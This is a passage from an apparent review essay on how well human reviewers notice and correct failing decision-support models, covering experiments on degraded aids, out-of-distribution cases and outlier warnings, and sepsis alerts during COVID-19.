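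The hotline workers and the intensive-care doctors had their own evidence about the case, while the doctors in the invented-disease experiment had almost none. But access to information isn't enough, because the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had a full set of findings and their diagnostic accuracy still fell 11 points. Reviewers also have to use the information, and it must be free of the fault that affected the algorithm. If the wrong zeros in Allegheny had been in the county's records as well as in the score, workers would have seen the same false history that the model used.

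Reviewers can also get independent information from another machine. In a later trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT advice that contained errors in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the advice. The trial couldn't separate the effects of the signal and the benchmark figure, and the signal would be less useful if all the models tended to make the same mistakes.

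Plausibility probably explains much of the difference between the two hospital experiments' results. An extreme dose looks wrong to any specialist, whereas pneumonia is a reasonable guess for an 80-year-old who can't breathe. Clinicians seem to have judged the biased model's answer, which was plausible despite the absurd reason behind it. This suggests that review protects poorly against silent failures, since most models that go wrong continue to produce ordinary-looking outputs.

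Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants with support from a supposed AI, which came either before or after they gave their own verdict. Wrong support did more harm when it came first. In an experiment described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, doctors also deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before making up their minds. Asking for the reviewer's judgement first is therefore one of the better-supported safeguards, but it is labour-intensive because the reviewer has to do the whole job before the model contributes anything.

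The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study had all these advantages at once, along with plenty of time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They also saw errors far more often than reviewers of a working model would. A third of the AI's recommendations were dangerous, and in the experiments by Jabbour, Qazi and their colleagues, half the cases with AI input had planted errors. Research on rare targets suggests that people would catch a smaller share of errors if errors were less common.

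The signal-detection model gives a rough idea of how much smaller. Stopping 83% of dangerous doses and 29% of safe ones corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. If only 1% of recommendations were dangerous, doctors who kept the same threshold would stop about 35 safe doses for every dangerous one. Doctors who stopped only 1% of safe doses would catch about a fifth of the dangerous ones.

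## Whether users notice a decision aid getting worse

A reviewer who misses individual errors may still realise after a run of them that the aid has changed, and then stop using it and warn others. Researchers test this by giving people a good decision aid and then making it worse without telling them.

### Heart sounds from a failing aid

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues comes closest to a silent failure in medicine. Its 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 more experienced doctors. Each judged 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, with graphs of the sound to look at. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right for the first ten recordings, 60% for the second ten, 50% for the third and none for the last. The published procedure doesn't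 include telling participants the right answers.

Participants' accuracy with the aid fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them also answered before seeing each recommendation, and their unaided performance did not decline significantly. The later recordings were therefore probably not much harder, and bad advice explains most of the drop. The 58% is also less impressive than it looks, because guessing at random would have corrected half of the AI's errors in the last block.

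Six participants reported noticing the decline unprompted, and 18 did when asked. These counts come from open-ended answers and could be off by a few, because the two people who coded the answers agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences.

Without feedback, participants could see only how often the AI disagreed with them. A participant who is right 75% of the time alone, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would expect to disagree with it on three of the first ten recordings, four or five in each of the next two blocks, and seven or eight in the last. If the AI had not changed, five or more disagreements in ten would happen by chance about 15% of the time, so neither middle block would look very suspicious. Seven or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so by the end an attentive participant would have had strong evidence that something had changed.

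But a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. Someone who believes the AI is 96% accurate may blame their own hearing, and the participants' ratings fit this explanation. Among those who answered before seeing the recommendation, confidence in that first answer had fallen significantly by the third block, although the answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI didn't fall significantly until the fourth block. Even then, average trust across all participants was 3.03 on a five-point scale, down from 3.40, so they were roughly neutral about an aid that was wrong every time. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to question themselves rather than the AI.

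### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the recommendation is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think about a case before they can rely on advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, and Agudo and colleagues had found that incorrect advice did less harm when people saw it after giving their own verdicts.

Judging before seeing the advice did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. This difference could be due to chance, since the published averages and standard deviations imply a standard error of about seven percentage points. When asked about changes in the system, eight of the 24 participants who judged first reported reduced reliability, compared with ten of the 24 who saw the advice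 first.

Cognitive forcing makes people form their own answer first, but they may still give it up. These participants' first answers were about as accurate as before, but they abandoned many that were right. The intensive-care doctors in London also chose their own doses first, and they stopped most of the dangerous recommendations. They could recognise a dangerous dose, whereas it is easy to doubt a heart murmur on hearing it again. Judging first may therefore help most when people would otherwise not think about the case, and less when they don't trust their own conclusion.

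The experiment's design limits what it can prove. Every participant met the blocks in the same order, so Schlicker and colleagues can't rule out order effects, and the decline was much steeper than most real ones. In the last block, they paired each sound with graphs from a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction. This mismatch may explain some of the loss of accuracy in that block. It is less likely to explain why few participants noticed the malfunction, because it gave them another clue.

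Participants also could not examine a patient or check vital signs, unlike the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who could consult a family's records. Participants' professional experience made no apparent difference to the results, but the study included only 11 experienced doctors and could have missed a moderate effect.

### A chess adviser that became unreliable

Feedback might help users see whether the aid or their own judgement is at fault. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 puzzles. On each puzzle, players chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, made a final move and then learned whether it was advantageous. They gained five points for a good move and lost five for a bad one, and those who finished with more than 40 points won a prize.

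In Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, the AI gave half of the players good suggestions 80% of the time on the first 20 puzzles, then, without warning, only 20% of the time on the last ten. Its bad suggestion was always the seventh-best move, chosen to put the player at a disadvantage.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that these players' final moves were good on 69.6% of puzzles 11 to 20, 20.8% of the next five and 32.8% of the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the suggestion showed no comparable drop, so the players hadn't become worse at chess. Copying every suggestion after the change would have produced about 20% good moves, so at first the players did about as badly as if they had copied everything.

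Liu summarises such a decline with a measure of functional loss. Let q₀ be a person's performance before the aid gets worse, and qₖ their performance in the kth period afterwards. The average loss over K periods is

L = (1/K) Σ max(0, 1 − qₖ/q₀)

For the chess players, q₁/q₀ is 0.208/0.696, or about 0.30, and q₂/q₀ is about 0.47. The losses are 0.70 and 0.53, which average 0.615, so players lost about 61% of their earlier performance over the ten puzzles. The measure reflects both the size of a loss and how long it lasts, so a small, brief loss scores better than a large, lasting one. Among the 48 players whose earlier success rate was at least 30%, only four got back to 90% of that rate in the last five puzzles.

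The baseline, q₀, includes the help of a good AI, so players may look worse at adapting than they were. Suppose a player finds a good move 35% of the time alone and 70% of the time with a good AI. If the AI fails and the player ignores it from the next puzzle on, they still have a functional loss of 50%. The measure therefore combines the loss of a useful tool with the harm of following a bad one, and only the harm is a failure of review.

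The 12-point improvement between the two groups of five puzzles is better evidence of adaptation. Players ended up doing better than the AI alone, which meets the easier of the two definitions of successful review. Liu's analysis tests whether their first moves changed, but not whether their final moves were still worse than their first ones, so it doesn't show whether they met the stricter definition. Ten puzzles are also too few to show whether the recovery would have continued.

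Players had feedback after every puzzle, but it may not have given them the information they needed, because it rated only the final move. A player who gave up a good move for the AI's bad one learned that the final move was bad, but not that their own first choice had been good. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found that players often blamed themselves for bad results and fell into a "vicious cycle" of relying on a poor AI. Players' willingness to accept suggestions depended on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI.

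Similarly, the doctors listening to heart sounds became less sure of themselves, though their hearing stayed as good as before. Carnegie Mellon University also describes a study in which people designing trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs, lost self-confidence when their AI's accuracy changed, even if it had improved.

### Slow declines

Accuracy fell sharply in both of these experiments. Researchers at Dalhousie University have studied slower declines. They asked people which colour was more common in images made of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. For one group, an aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% over 300 images, dropping ten percentage points after every 50 images. For another group, it rose from 50% to 100% in the same steps.

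In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues gave people no feedback but mentioned beforehand that the aid's accuracy could vary between locations. People's trust fell, after a delay, as the aid got worse, but it also fell in the group whose aid was improving. A fall in trust is therefore weak evidence that people noticed the aid getting worse, unless a comparison group shows that trust would otherwise have held steady.

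In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people gave their own answer before they saw the aid's recommendation, so the researchers could measure how often they switched to the aid's answer when the two differed. As the aid got worse, people switched slightly less often, by about three percentage points per block of 50 images, a trend on the edge of statistical significance. Their reported trust didn't change. Their final accuracy fell with the aid's, and the researchers think that following the aid when it was least reliable made people's final answers less accurate than their first ones.

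In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told people the right answer after each of 300 images and paid them according to their accuracy. The researchers expected trust to follow the aid's reliability, but it stayed flat both in the group that started with a perfect aid and in the group that started with a bad one. The first group trusted the aid more throughout, and its accuracy depended more strongly on the aid's, so first impressions seem to have mattered more than the feedback.

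These results are less damning than they appear, because the task was so hard that an imperfect aid was still useful. Someone who is right 65% of the time alone should keep following an aid whose accuracy has fallen from 100% to 70%, if they can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Their own accuracy will fall, but it would be lower without the aid. Such a person would have done better without the aid only in the last two blocks, when it was right 60% and then 50% of the time.

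### People who did adjust

The best evidence that people can adjust comes from a simulated maritime surveillance task. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, had people classify ships using an automated aid whose accuracy changed. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, later analysed these results with those of an earlier experiment, covering 240 students in all.

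After every ship, the students saw the right answer, their own answer and the aid's. They then estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be right. This feedback was much clearer than what the chess players got, because the students could see which answers were wrong.

In one experiment, the researchers told students that the aid had been 90% accurate in the past, and it remained so for the first 40 ships. For the next 40, its accuracy dropped without warning to 70%, 50% or 30%, depending on the group, before returning to 90%. Across the experiments, students' average estimates of the aid's accuracy moved towards the true figure but lagged behind and never fully reached it.

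The average hides large differences between individuals. Strickland and colleagues fitted several models of learning to each student's estimates. One was a model with no learning at all, in which a student's estimate varies around a constant value. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, the share best described by no learning was:

| Aid's accuracy after the drop | Students who showed no learning |
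|---|---|
| 70% | 47% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 30% | 4% |

Nearly everyone adjusted to the largest drop, but only about half adjusted to the smallest. A fall from 90% to 70% should usually show up after about 20 known outcomes, and the students had 40, so a shortage of cases doesn't explain why the rest failed to adjust. If the aid had still been 90% accurate, the chance of 12 or more errors in 40 ships would have been about 1 in 2,500.

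The learning models help to explain why people lag. In the simplest, known as the delta rule, a person changes their estimate r a little after each case:

new r = old r + α × (outcome − old r)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. Suppose someone with α = 0.02 believes an aid is 90% accurate when its accuracy falls to 50%. After 40 more cases, they would still put its accuracy at about 68% on average. With α = 0.35, a single error would lower their estimate from 90% to below 60%, but the next few correct answers would restore most of it.

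The model that fitted best overall combines a slow learner with a fast one. In this model, people use the slow estimate by default and switch to the fast one when the two are far apart. The slow learner's average learning rates were between 0.01 and 0.04, so its estimate would change very slowly. The fast learner reacts to a run of errors, but the effect fades quickly once the aid gets a few cases right. A mostly reliable aid that has become somewhat worse will still produce many such runs of correct answers.

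Hutchinson and colleagues found that after a period of low reliability, people continued to underestimate the aid when it was working well again. Hospital staff who noticed a fault in a model may therefore be reluctant to use the repaired version.

### Size of the drop, feedback and experience

The experiments differ in too many ways for a formal comparison, but putting them side by side makes some explanations look better than others.

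| Experiment | Change in the aid's accuracy | Good spell beforehand | Feedback on each case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds (Schlicker and colleagues) | 90% to 60%, 50% and 0% | 10 cases | None described | Few noticed, and accuracy fell |
| Chess (Liu) | 80% to 20% | 20 cases | On the final move only | Sharp loss, then partial recovery |
| Colours (Holland and colleagues) | 100% to 50% in small steps | 50 cases | None | Trust flat, slightly less reliance |
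| Colours (Holland and Neyedli) | 100% to 50% in small steps | 50 cases | The right answer | Trust flat, and accuracy fell |
| Ships (Strickland and colleagues) | 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% | 40 cases | All three answers | Most adjusted to the larger drops |

The size of the drop seems to affect whether users notice it. The ship experiment gives the clearest evidence because it varied the size while keeping the task and the feedback the same. But a large drop isn't always enough. The heart-sound experiment had the largest drop, and most participants didn't report it, most likely because they had no way to check whether they or the aid was right.

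Feedback seems to help more when it shows that the aid was wrong than when it shows only that the final decision was wrong. But the second colour experiment gave people the right answer every time and their trust still didn't change, so feedback alone isn't enough. One possible explanation is that the aid got worse gradually. Another is that the ship experiment asked students to estimate the aid's accuracy after every case, which made them think about it much more often than a rating every ten images would. Reviewers at work usually aren't asked to estimate an aid's accuracy at all.

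People may also have trouble judging an aid's quality even when that quality is stable. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people trying to detect lies relied about equally on low-, medium- and high-quality AI advisers when they had no information about the advisers' quality. When they had that information, they relied less on the low- and medium-quality advisers.

The effect of long experience is the hardest to judge. The periods of good performance in these studies lasted 10 to 50 cases, while a doctor may use a reliable aid for years. That doctor would know better how the aid normally behaves and might notice a sudden change more easily. But they would also have more reason to trust the aid, and research on vigilance suggests they would watch it less closely. People who started with the perfect colour aid did become more dependent on it, which supports this concern, but extrapolating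 from an hour's work to several years is a guess.

### Noticing, relying less and performing well

These experiments show that saying an aid has got worse, relying on it less, and keeping up one's own performance do not always occur together, although researchers often treat all three as signs of the same ability.

People can rely less on an aid without reporting that it has got worse, as in the colour experiment that measured how often they switched answers. They can also lower their opinion of an aid without changing their behaviour. Hutchinson and colleagues found that a period of low reliability widened the gap between how reliable people thought the aid was and how often they accepted its advice. Whether people accepted advice depended partly on whether they thought the aid was better than they were, so someone who has lost confidence in both the aid and themselves may keep following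 it.

People who rely less on a decision aid after it gets worse can still perform well below their unaided level. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time alone, makes errors independently of the aid's, and defers to the aid in a random half of their disagreements. When the aid is 90% accurate, the reviewer's accuracy is 85%, which is better than working alone. If the aid's accuracy falls to 50%, the reviewer's falls to 65%. If the reviewer notices and defers half as often, their accuracy rises to 72.5%, still 7.5 points below their unaided accuracy. To get back to 80%, they must stop deferring entirely or learn to recognise when the aid is right.

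Liu offers a second measure that isolates this kind of harm by comparing people's accuracy before and after they saw the advice, using only cases in which the advice was wrong. On those cases, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% in a study of art judgements, and from 51% to 44% in a study of people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. The two groups started at almost the same level, so comparing only their final scores would have given much the same ranking, but it would not have shown that bad advice caused the losses.

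The same analysis shows why resisting bad advice doesn't prove that someone has noticed that it is bad. In the art study, people who were better at resisting wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. Some of them were probably reluctant to take any advice. Such a reviewer would do well in an experiment with a failing aid, but would reject much of the useful advice from an aid that works.

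Knowing more about one's own ability doesn't necessarily protect performance either. Liu also reanalysed a study of logical reasoning in which a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance to estimate it more accurately, reducing their average error from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial made no detectable difference to how well people did when the AI's advice was wrong.

A doctor who keeps performing well when the model fails protects only their own patients, while one who notices and reports the failure can also protect other doctors' patients. If doctors on a ward behaved like the participants in the heart-sound experiment, many of the model's bad recommendations would never reach a patient, but the hospital would have little idea that the model had failed.

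## Whether people trust a model less on unfamiliar inputs

A model can work as its developers intended and still give a poor prediction for a case unlike anything in its training data. A reviewer who recognised such a case could give that prediction less weight and keep using the model for everything else. To do this, the reviewer has to tell one case from the next while the model stays the same, whereas the doctors listening to heart sounds had to notice that their aid had got worse over time.

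### Keeping young defendants out of the training data

Researchers usually split a dataset at random, fit a model to one part and show people cases from the other, so those cases resemble the ones the model was fitted to. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, split their data by a single attribute instead, which simulates a covariate shift. In one task, the model predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. They fitted the model only to defendants aged 25 or over, then tested it on younger ones as well.

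They did the same with a second set of defendants, using a model that predicted reoffending within two years and was trained only on people aged 26 or over. In a third task, the model predicted from an online biography whether someone was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. It was trained on biographies of at least 281 characters, so the unfamiliar cases were the shorter ones. For each task, the researchers tried several splits and kept the one that reduced the model's accuracy most, so these drops are probably larger than a typical split would give.

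Each task had 1,296 online workers, divided into six groups, and each worker judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group never saw the AI at all. Two groups studied its predictions and explanations on a few practice cases and then worked alone, and the other three saw its predictions throughout. The first group provides a measure of unaided performance:

| Task | People alone, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
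|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Random guessing would be right half the time in the first two tasks, so the model was only slightly better than guessing on young defendants.

### A smaller gap behind a weaker model

On familiar cases, every group was less accurate than the model in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, the gap shrank in nearly every group. A few groups in the two tasks about defendants were slightly more accurate than the model, though never by a statistically significant margin, while people in the biography task were still clearly less accurate.

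The gap also shrank for the people in the table, who never saw a prediction and so couldn't have trusted the model less. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that people recognized when the model was unreliable. In the pretrial task, the people in the table went from 7.5 points behind the model to 0.9 points ahead because they got five points worse while the model got 13 points worse.

Liu and colleagues recognised this problem and also measured how often people gave the same answer as the model. For defendants, agreement was about ten points lower on unfamiliar cases. In the pretrial task, people were also less likely to agree with the model's wrong predictions when the defendant was young. The researchers suggest people seemed to recognise that the model was more likely to be wrong about these defendants.

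That interpretation is hard to accept as it stands, because agreement also fell in the group that never saw the AI. Some of the fall must therefore come from people and the model independently reaching different answers. In the reoffending task, agreement fell significantly in only one of the three groups that saw predictions throughout.

A better test of reliance compares people who saw the model's predictions with people who didn't, on the same kind of case. On unfamiliar cases, including both young defendants and short biographies, people who saw the predictions were generally more likely to give the model's wrong answers, so the advice was still influencing them.

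Following the model's predictions did little damage to people's accuracy. Suppose that people who see the predictions agree with the model in ten more cases out of 100, regardless of whether it is right. If the model is right 55% of the time, they gain 5.5 correct answers and lose 4.5, a net gain of one. With defendants, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the groups. With biographies, seeing the predictions generally helped even on unfamiliar cases, because the model was right 77% of the time and people working alone were right 68% of the time.

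### Experimenting with the model

Liu and colleagues also tested whether people would find the model's weak points if they could experiment with it. Some workers saw a static explanation that highlighted in colour the facts or words that had pushed the prediction one way or the other. Others could change a defendant's age, record or offence, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

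The interactive version made people no more accurate and no less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, the group that had it throughout agreed with wrong predictions more than any other group. Yet in both tasks about defendants, people found the AI's help more useful with the interactive version. In the pretrial task, people with the interactive version were also more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less likely to name previous convictions, one of the three best predictors.

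One explanation is that the controls showed people how a change of age affects the prediction, but not that the model had been trained on nobody under 25. People could then judge the model only by whether its reasoning seemed sensible, which can mislead them. In a pilot study, one participant objected that the model associated violent offences with keeping to the terms of release. That pattern was in the data, and Liu and colleagues guess that it arose because people facing serious charges have more reason to comply.

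*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar finding. In its experiment, richer displays of an AI's advice changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. When people overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

### More reliance where the model is worse

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied reliance under covariate shift, and their result seems to be the opposite of Liu and colleagues' main finding. According to the summary by Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. Liu and colleagues mention that Chiang and Yin studied people who were aware of the shift. If so, knowing in general terms that the data have changed may not be enough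 to make people more careful.

The two results are compatible, because reviewers can catch up with a model's accuracy without trusting it less. For example, a model might be right on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while a reviewer working alone is right on 70% and 65%. The reviewer might follow the model on a random half of the familiar cases and 70% of the unfamiliar ones, and use their own judgement on the rest.

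| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 60% |
| Reviewer alone | 70% | 65% |
| Share of cases where the reviewer follows the model | 50% | 70% |
| Reviewer with the model | 80% | 61.5% |

The reviewer goes from ten points behind the model to 1.5 points ahead of it while relying on it more, but would have done even better by ignoring it on the unfamiliar cases. This result would look encouraging in an experiment that compared the team only with the model.

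When people rely more on a model for unfamiliar inputs, it is probably because those inputs are often unfamiliar to them too. People are directly aware of their own doubt but have to infer the model's weakness, so a difficult case can make the model look like the safer choice. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that agreement with the AI was slightly higher on short biographies because people had too little information to go on. However, people working alone were more accurate on the short texts, so if they did feel less sure of themselves, they were mistaken.

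A case can also be outside the training data without looking difficult. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) argues that people predict how well an AI will do by imagining how well a person would do. A court official wouldn't expect a colleague to struggle with a 22-year-old defendant's case, and so has no reason to expect a model to struggle with it.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A formula such as a logistic regression tends to give probabilities closest to 0 or 1 for cases with extreme inputs, which are often the least common in the data it was fitted to. If reviewers respond as the fact-checkers did, they will look least carefully at some of the predictions that most need checking.

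### The same correction for every case

The experiments so far asked people to choose between answers. Many models instead predict a quantity, such as a length of stay or next month's demand, which a reviewer can adjust by any amount. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) studied these adjustments in *Warnings and Endorsements*. They call cases that resemble the training data inliers and other cases outliers. An AI usually makes larger errors on outliers, so people should correct it more there. The researchers expected people to correct both kinds of case by amounts that were too similar, a bias they call naïve adjusting.

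In an online experiment, some participants saw only inliers, some saw only outliers and some saw a mixture. On average, those who saw the mixture ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than the groups that saw only one kind.

In an invented example, an AI's predictions of hospital stays are one day too short for ordinary patients and nine days too short for patients older than any in its training data. A reviewer who sees only one of these groups learns roughly the right correction and is off by 1.2 days on average. A reviewer who sees both adds four days for the ordinary patients and six for the very old ones, and so is off by three days for each group.

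| Patients | Best correction | Reviewer's correction | Distance from the best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 day | 4 days | 3 days too long |
| Very old | 9 days | 6 days | 3 days too short |

Three days is 150% more than 1.2. The reviewer realised that the very old patients needed a larger correction, but made it far too small. The review also reduced accuracy for the ordinary patients, since the AI's own predictions for them were only one day out.

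The participants who saw only outliers did much better than those who saw a mixture, which supports one part of the case for review. People may cope reasonably well with a shift that affects everybody if they can learn the correction it calls for. They are likely to do worse with unusual cases scattered among ordinary ones. The problem could be worse than in the example if outliers are very rare. If one patient in 100 is very old and a reviewer applies the average correction to everyone, the reviewer will add about 1.1 days. That is almost perfect for ordinary patients but leaves the very old ones nearly eight days short.

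*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes a related bias, in which people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something valuable that it doesn't. In Meehl's example, if the formula puts the professor's chance of going to the cinema at 90%, and a friend who knows about his broken leg puts it at 2%, a friend who always gives the two predictions equal weight will say 46%. This wastes about half of the knowledge that defenders of human review count on.

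### When a program points out the unusual case

In a second experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues warned people when a case's features made it an outlier. The warning brought them 35% closer to the best prediction on average. A message endorsing inliers brought them 28% closer, and the two together brought them 49% closer. The messages also worked in a third experiment, with cases only slightly outside the range of the training data, which the researchers call "fringeliers".

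So people could use the information once a program supplied it. They still had to make the correction themselves, so much of the trouble in the first experiment must have come from failing to recognise outliers or to think about them enough. This weakens the claim that reviewers will spot unfamiliar cases unprompted, but it supports the view that they can help with such cases.

The messages didn't remove the bias. If the 49% reduction applied to the first experiment's figures, people who saw a mixture of cases would still be roughly 25% to 40% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind. The explicit endorsement helped even though it adds no information if the program warns about every outlier, because any case without a warning must then be an inlier. Perhaps people don't draw conclusions from a missing warning.

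Like a drift detector that compares inputs, a program can produce such a warning without waiting for outcomes, but it will miss concept drift. It will also miss a corrupted value that falls within the normal range.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes an experiment in which people saw a score based on dataset shift alongside the output of several health models. They were more willing to act on a positive result when the score was high and less willing when it was low. The effect was largest for images and weaker for audio and motion data. People also learned to pick out suitable inputs themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their choices and the high-scoring inputs averaged 0.75 for images and 0.64 for motion data. People seem to learn to recognise unfamiliar data more easily when they can make sense of the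 data. These results concern trust and willingness to act, though, and people can become more discriminating in their trust without making much better decisions.

How people are told about a model's uncertainty probably affects how much they rely on it. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) reports that showing people a model's full range of plausible values moved their estimates closer to its prediction, whatever the shape or width of that range. A wide range means the prediction is uncertain, so it should have made people rely on the prediction less. Perhaps they took the extra detail as a sign of quality. A plain statement that a case is unlike the training data is harder to misread this way.

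People can also look in advance for where a model is reliable, by examining many outputs at once. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules for when to trust a program that detects toxic comments. When the program's training data came from the same community as the comments, following these rules worked better than using either the program or ordinary keyword filters alone. When the training data came from elsewhere, following the rules still worked better than using the program alone, but worse than using the ordinary filters. The workers had evidently identified some of the comments that the unfamiliar model handled well, but not enough to make it worth using.

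### Online workers and simple models

Most of this evidence comes from people doing an unfamiliar task for a few minutes. In Liu and colleagues' study, workers took a median of about nine minutes and, working alone, were right about young defendants only 55% of the time. People who know this little about a task can't add much when a model fails. A judge or a nurse usually has more information about the case, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did, and may know which kinds of people rarely appear in the records.

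It is less certain whether expertise makes people adjust their trust. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes research in which wrong AI assistance did not mislead clinicians, who did best when shown a prediction without an explanation. But in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points. Neither result settles how professionals treat a generally sound model when a case falls outside its training data.

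Liu and colleagues used linear models, with only seven inputs for defendants. These models are old, but similar formulas still produce many risk scores, including the one for US veterans. The findings on naïve adjusting should apply best in similar settings, where a program can list a model's inputs and check each against a known range. DosSantos DiSorbo was presenting that work by October 2023, so it provides little evidence about how people treat the much more capable systems released since.

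Language models make the problem harder in at least two ways. Their training data have no simple boundary like an age of 25, so a program can't easily warn users that a question falls outside them. They also resemble people more closely, and *Human Learning about AI* identifies this as a reason users judge an AI by human standards. In that research, people lost more trust after an answer that seemed unreasonable to a human than after an equally uninformative one that seemed reasonable. A fluent, plausible mistake on an unfamiliar question would therefore reduce users' trust less than an absurd one.

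## What people did when COVID-19 disrupted deployed models

Experiments with failing decision aids use failures that researchers invented. But in the spring of 2020, COVID-19 changed the inputs to many deployed models within a few weeks, while professionals were relying on them. Defenders of human review often cite a pandemic as the kind of event it guards against, so COVID-19 should be a good test of their claim.

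A clean test of human review would compare outcomes in two similar groups of cases as the same model went through the same shift. People could override the model or switch it off in one group, while its outputs would take effect unchanged in the other. Ideally, people in a third group would work without the model. Nobody seems to have run such a test, so the evidence comes from separate episodes that each supply part of it. Comparing 2020 with 2019 is a poor substitute because patients, treatments and staffing changed along with the data.

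### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the records-software company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 triggers an alert. Finlayson and colleagues had reported that the hospital switched these alerts off in April 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined past scores from Michigan and three other health systems. They aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

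| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Wong and colleagues think that cancelled operations and sicker patients can explain the higher share. Cancelled operations alone can't explain it, because even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be a share of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, from COVID-19 cases that looked like sepsis to the model, or from both.

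In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study and heads the Michigan committee that oversees clinical AI. Singh said the pause resulted from nurses' reports of alerts at levels that felt "untenable". The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. At the average rates in the table, a ward of 30 patients would have gone from about three alerts a day to about six. Nurses could notice that increase without statistics and without judging whether any individual alert was wrong.

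A program could probably have detected the rise in alerts sooner. Two weeks after the first case, the share of patients with alerts had already risen by more than half, although the total number of alerts was up by only 9%. But the program would have shown only that alerts were more common, and someone would still have had to decide whether to turn them off.

### A pause without a measure of accuracy

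It is hard to say whether Michigan was right to switch the model off, because Wong and colleagues did not evaluate its accuracy. The alert counts and the nurses' complaints are consistent with the same proportion of alerts being correct as before, and also with all the extra alerts being false. Suppose that one alert in ten was correct before the pandemic, or about 95 a day across the 24 hospitals. If that proportion stayed the same, there were about 136 correct alerts a day three weeks after the first case, and switching the model off would have lost more correct alerts than before the pandemic. If all the extra alerts were false, there were still 95 correct alerts a day, among 1,268 false ones.

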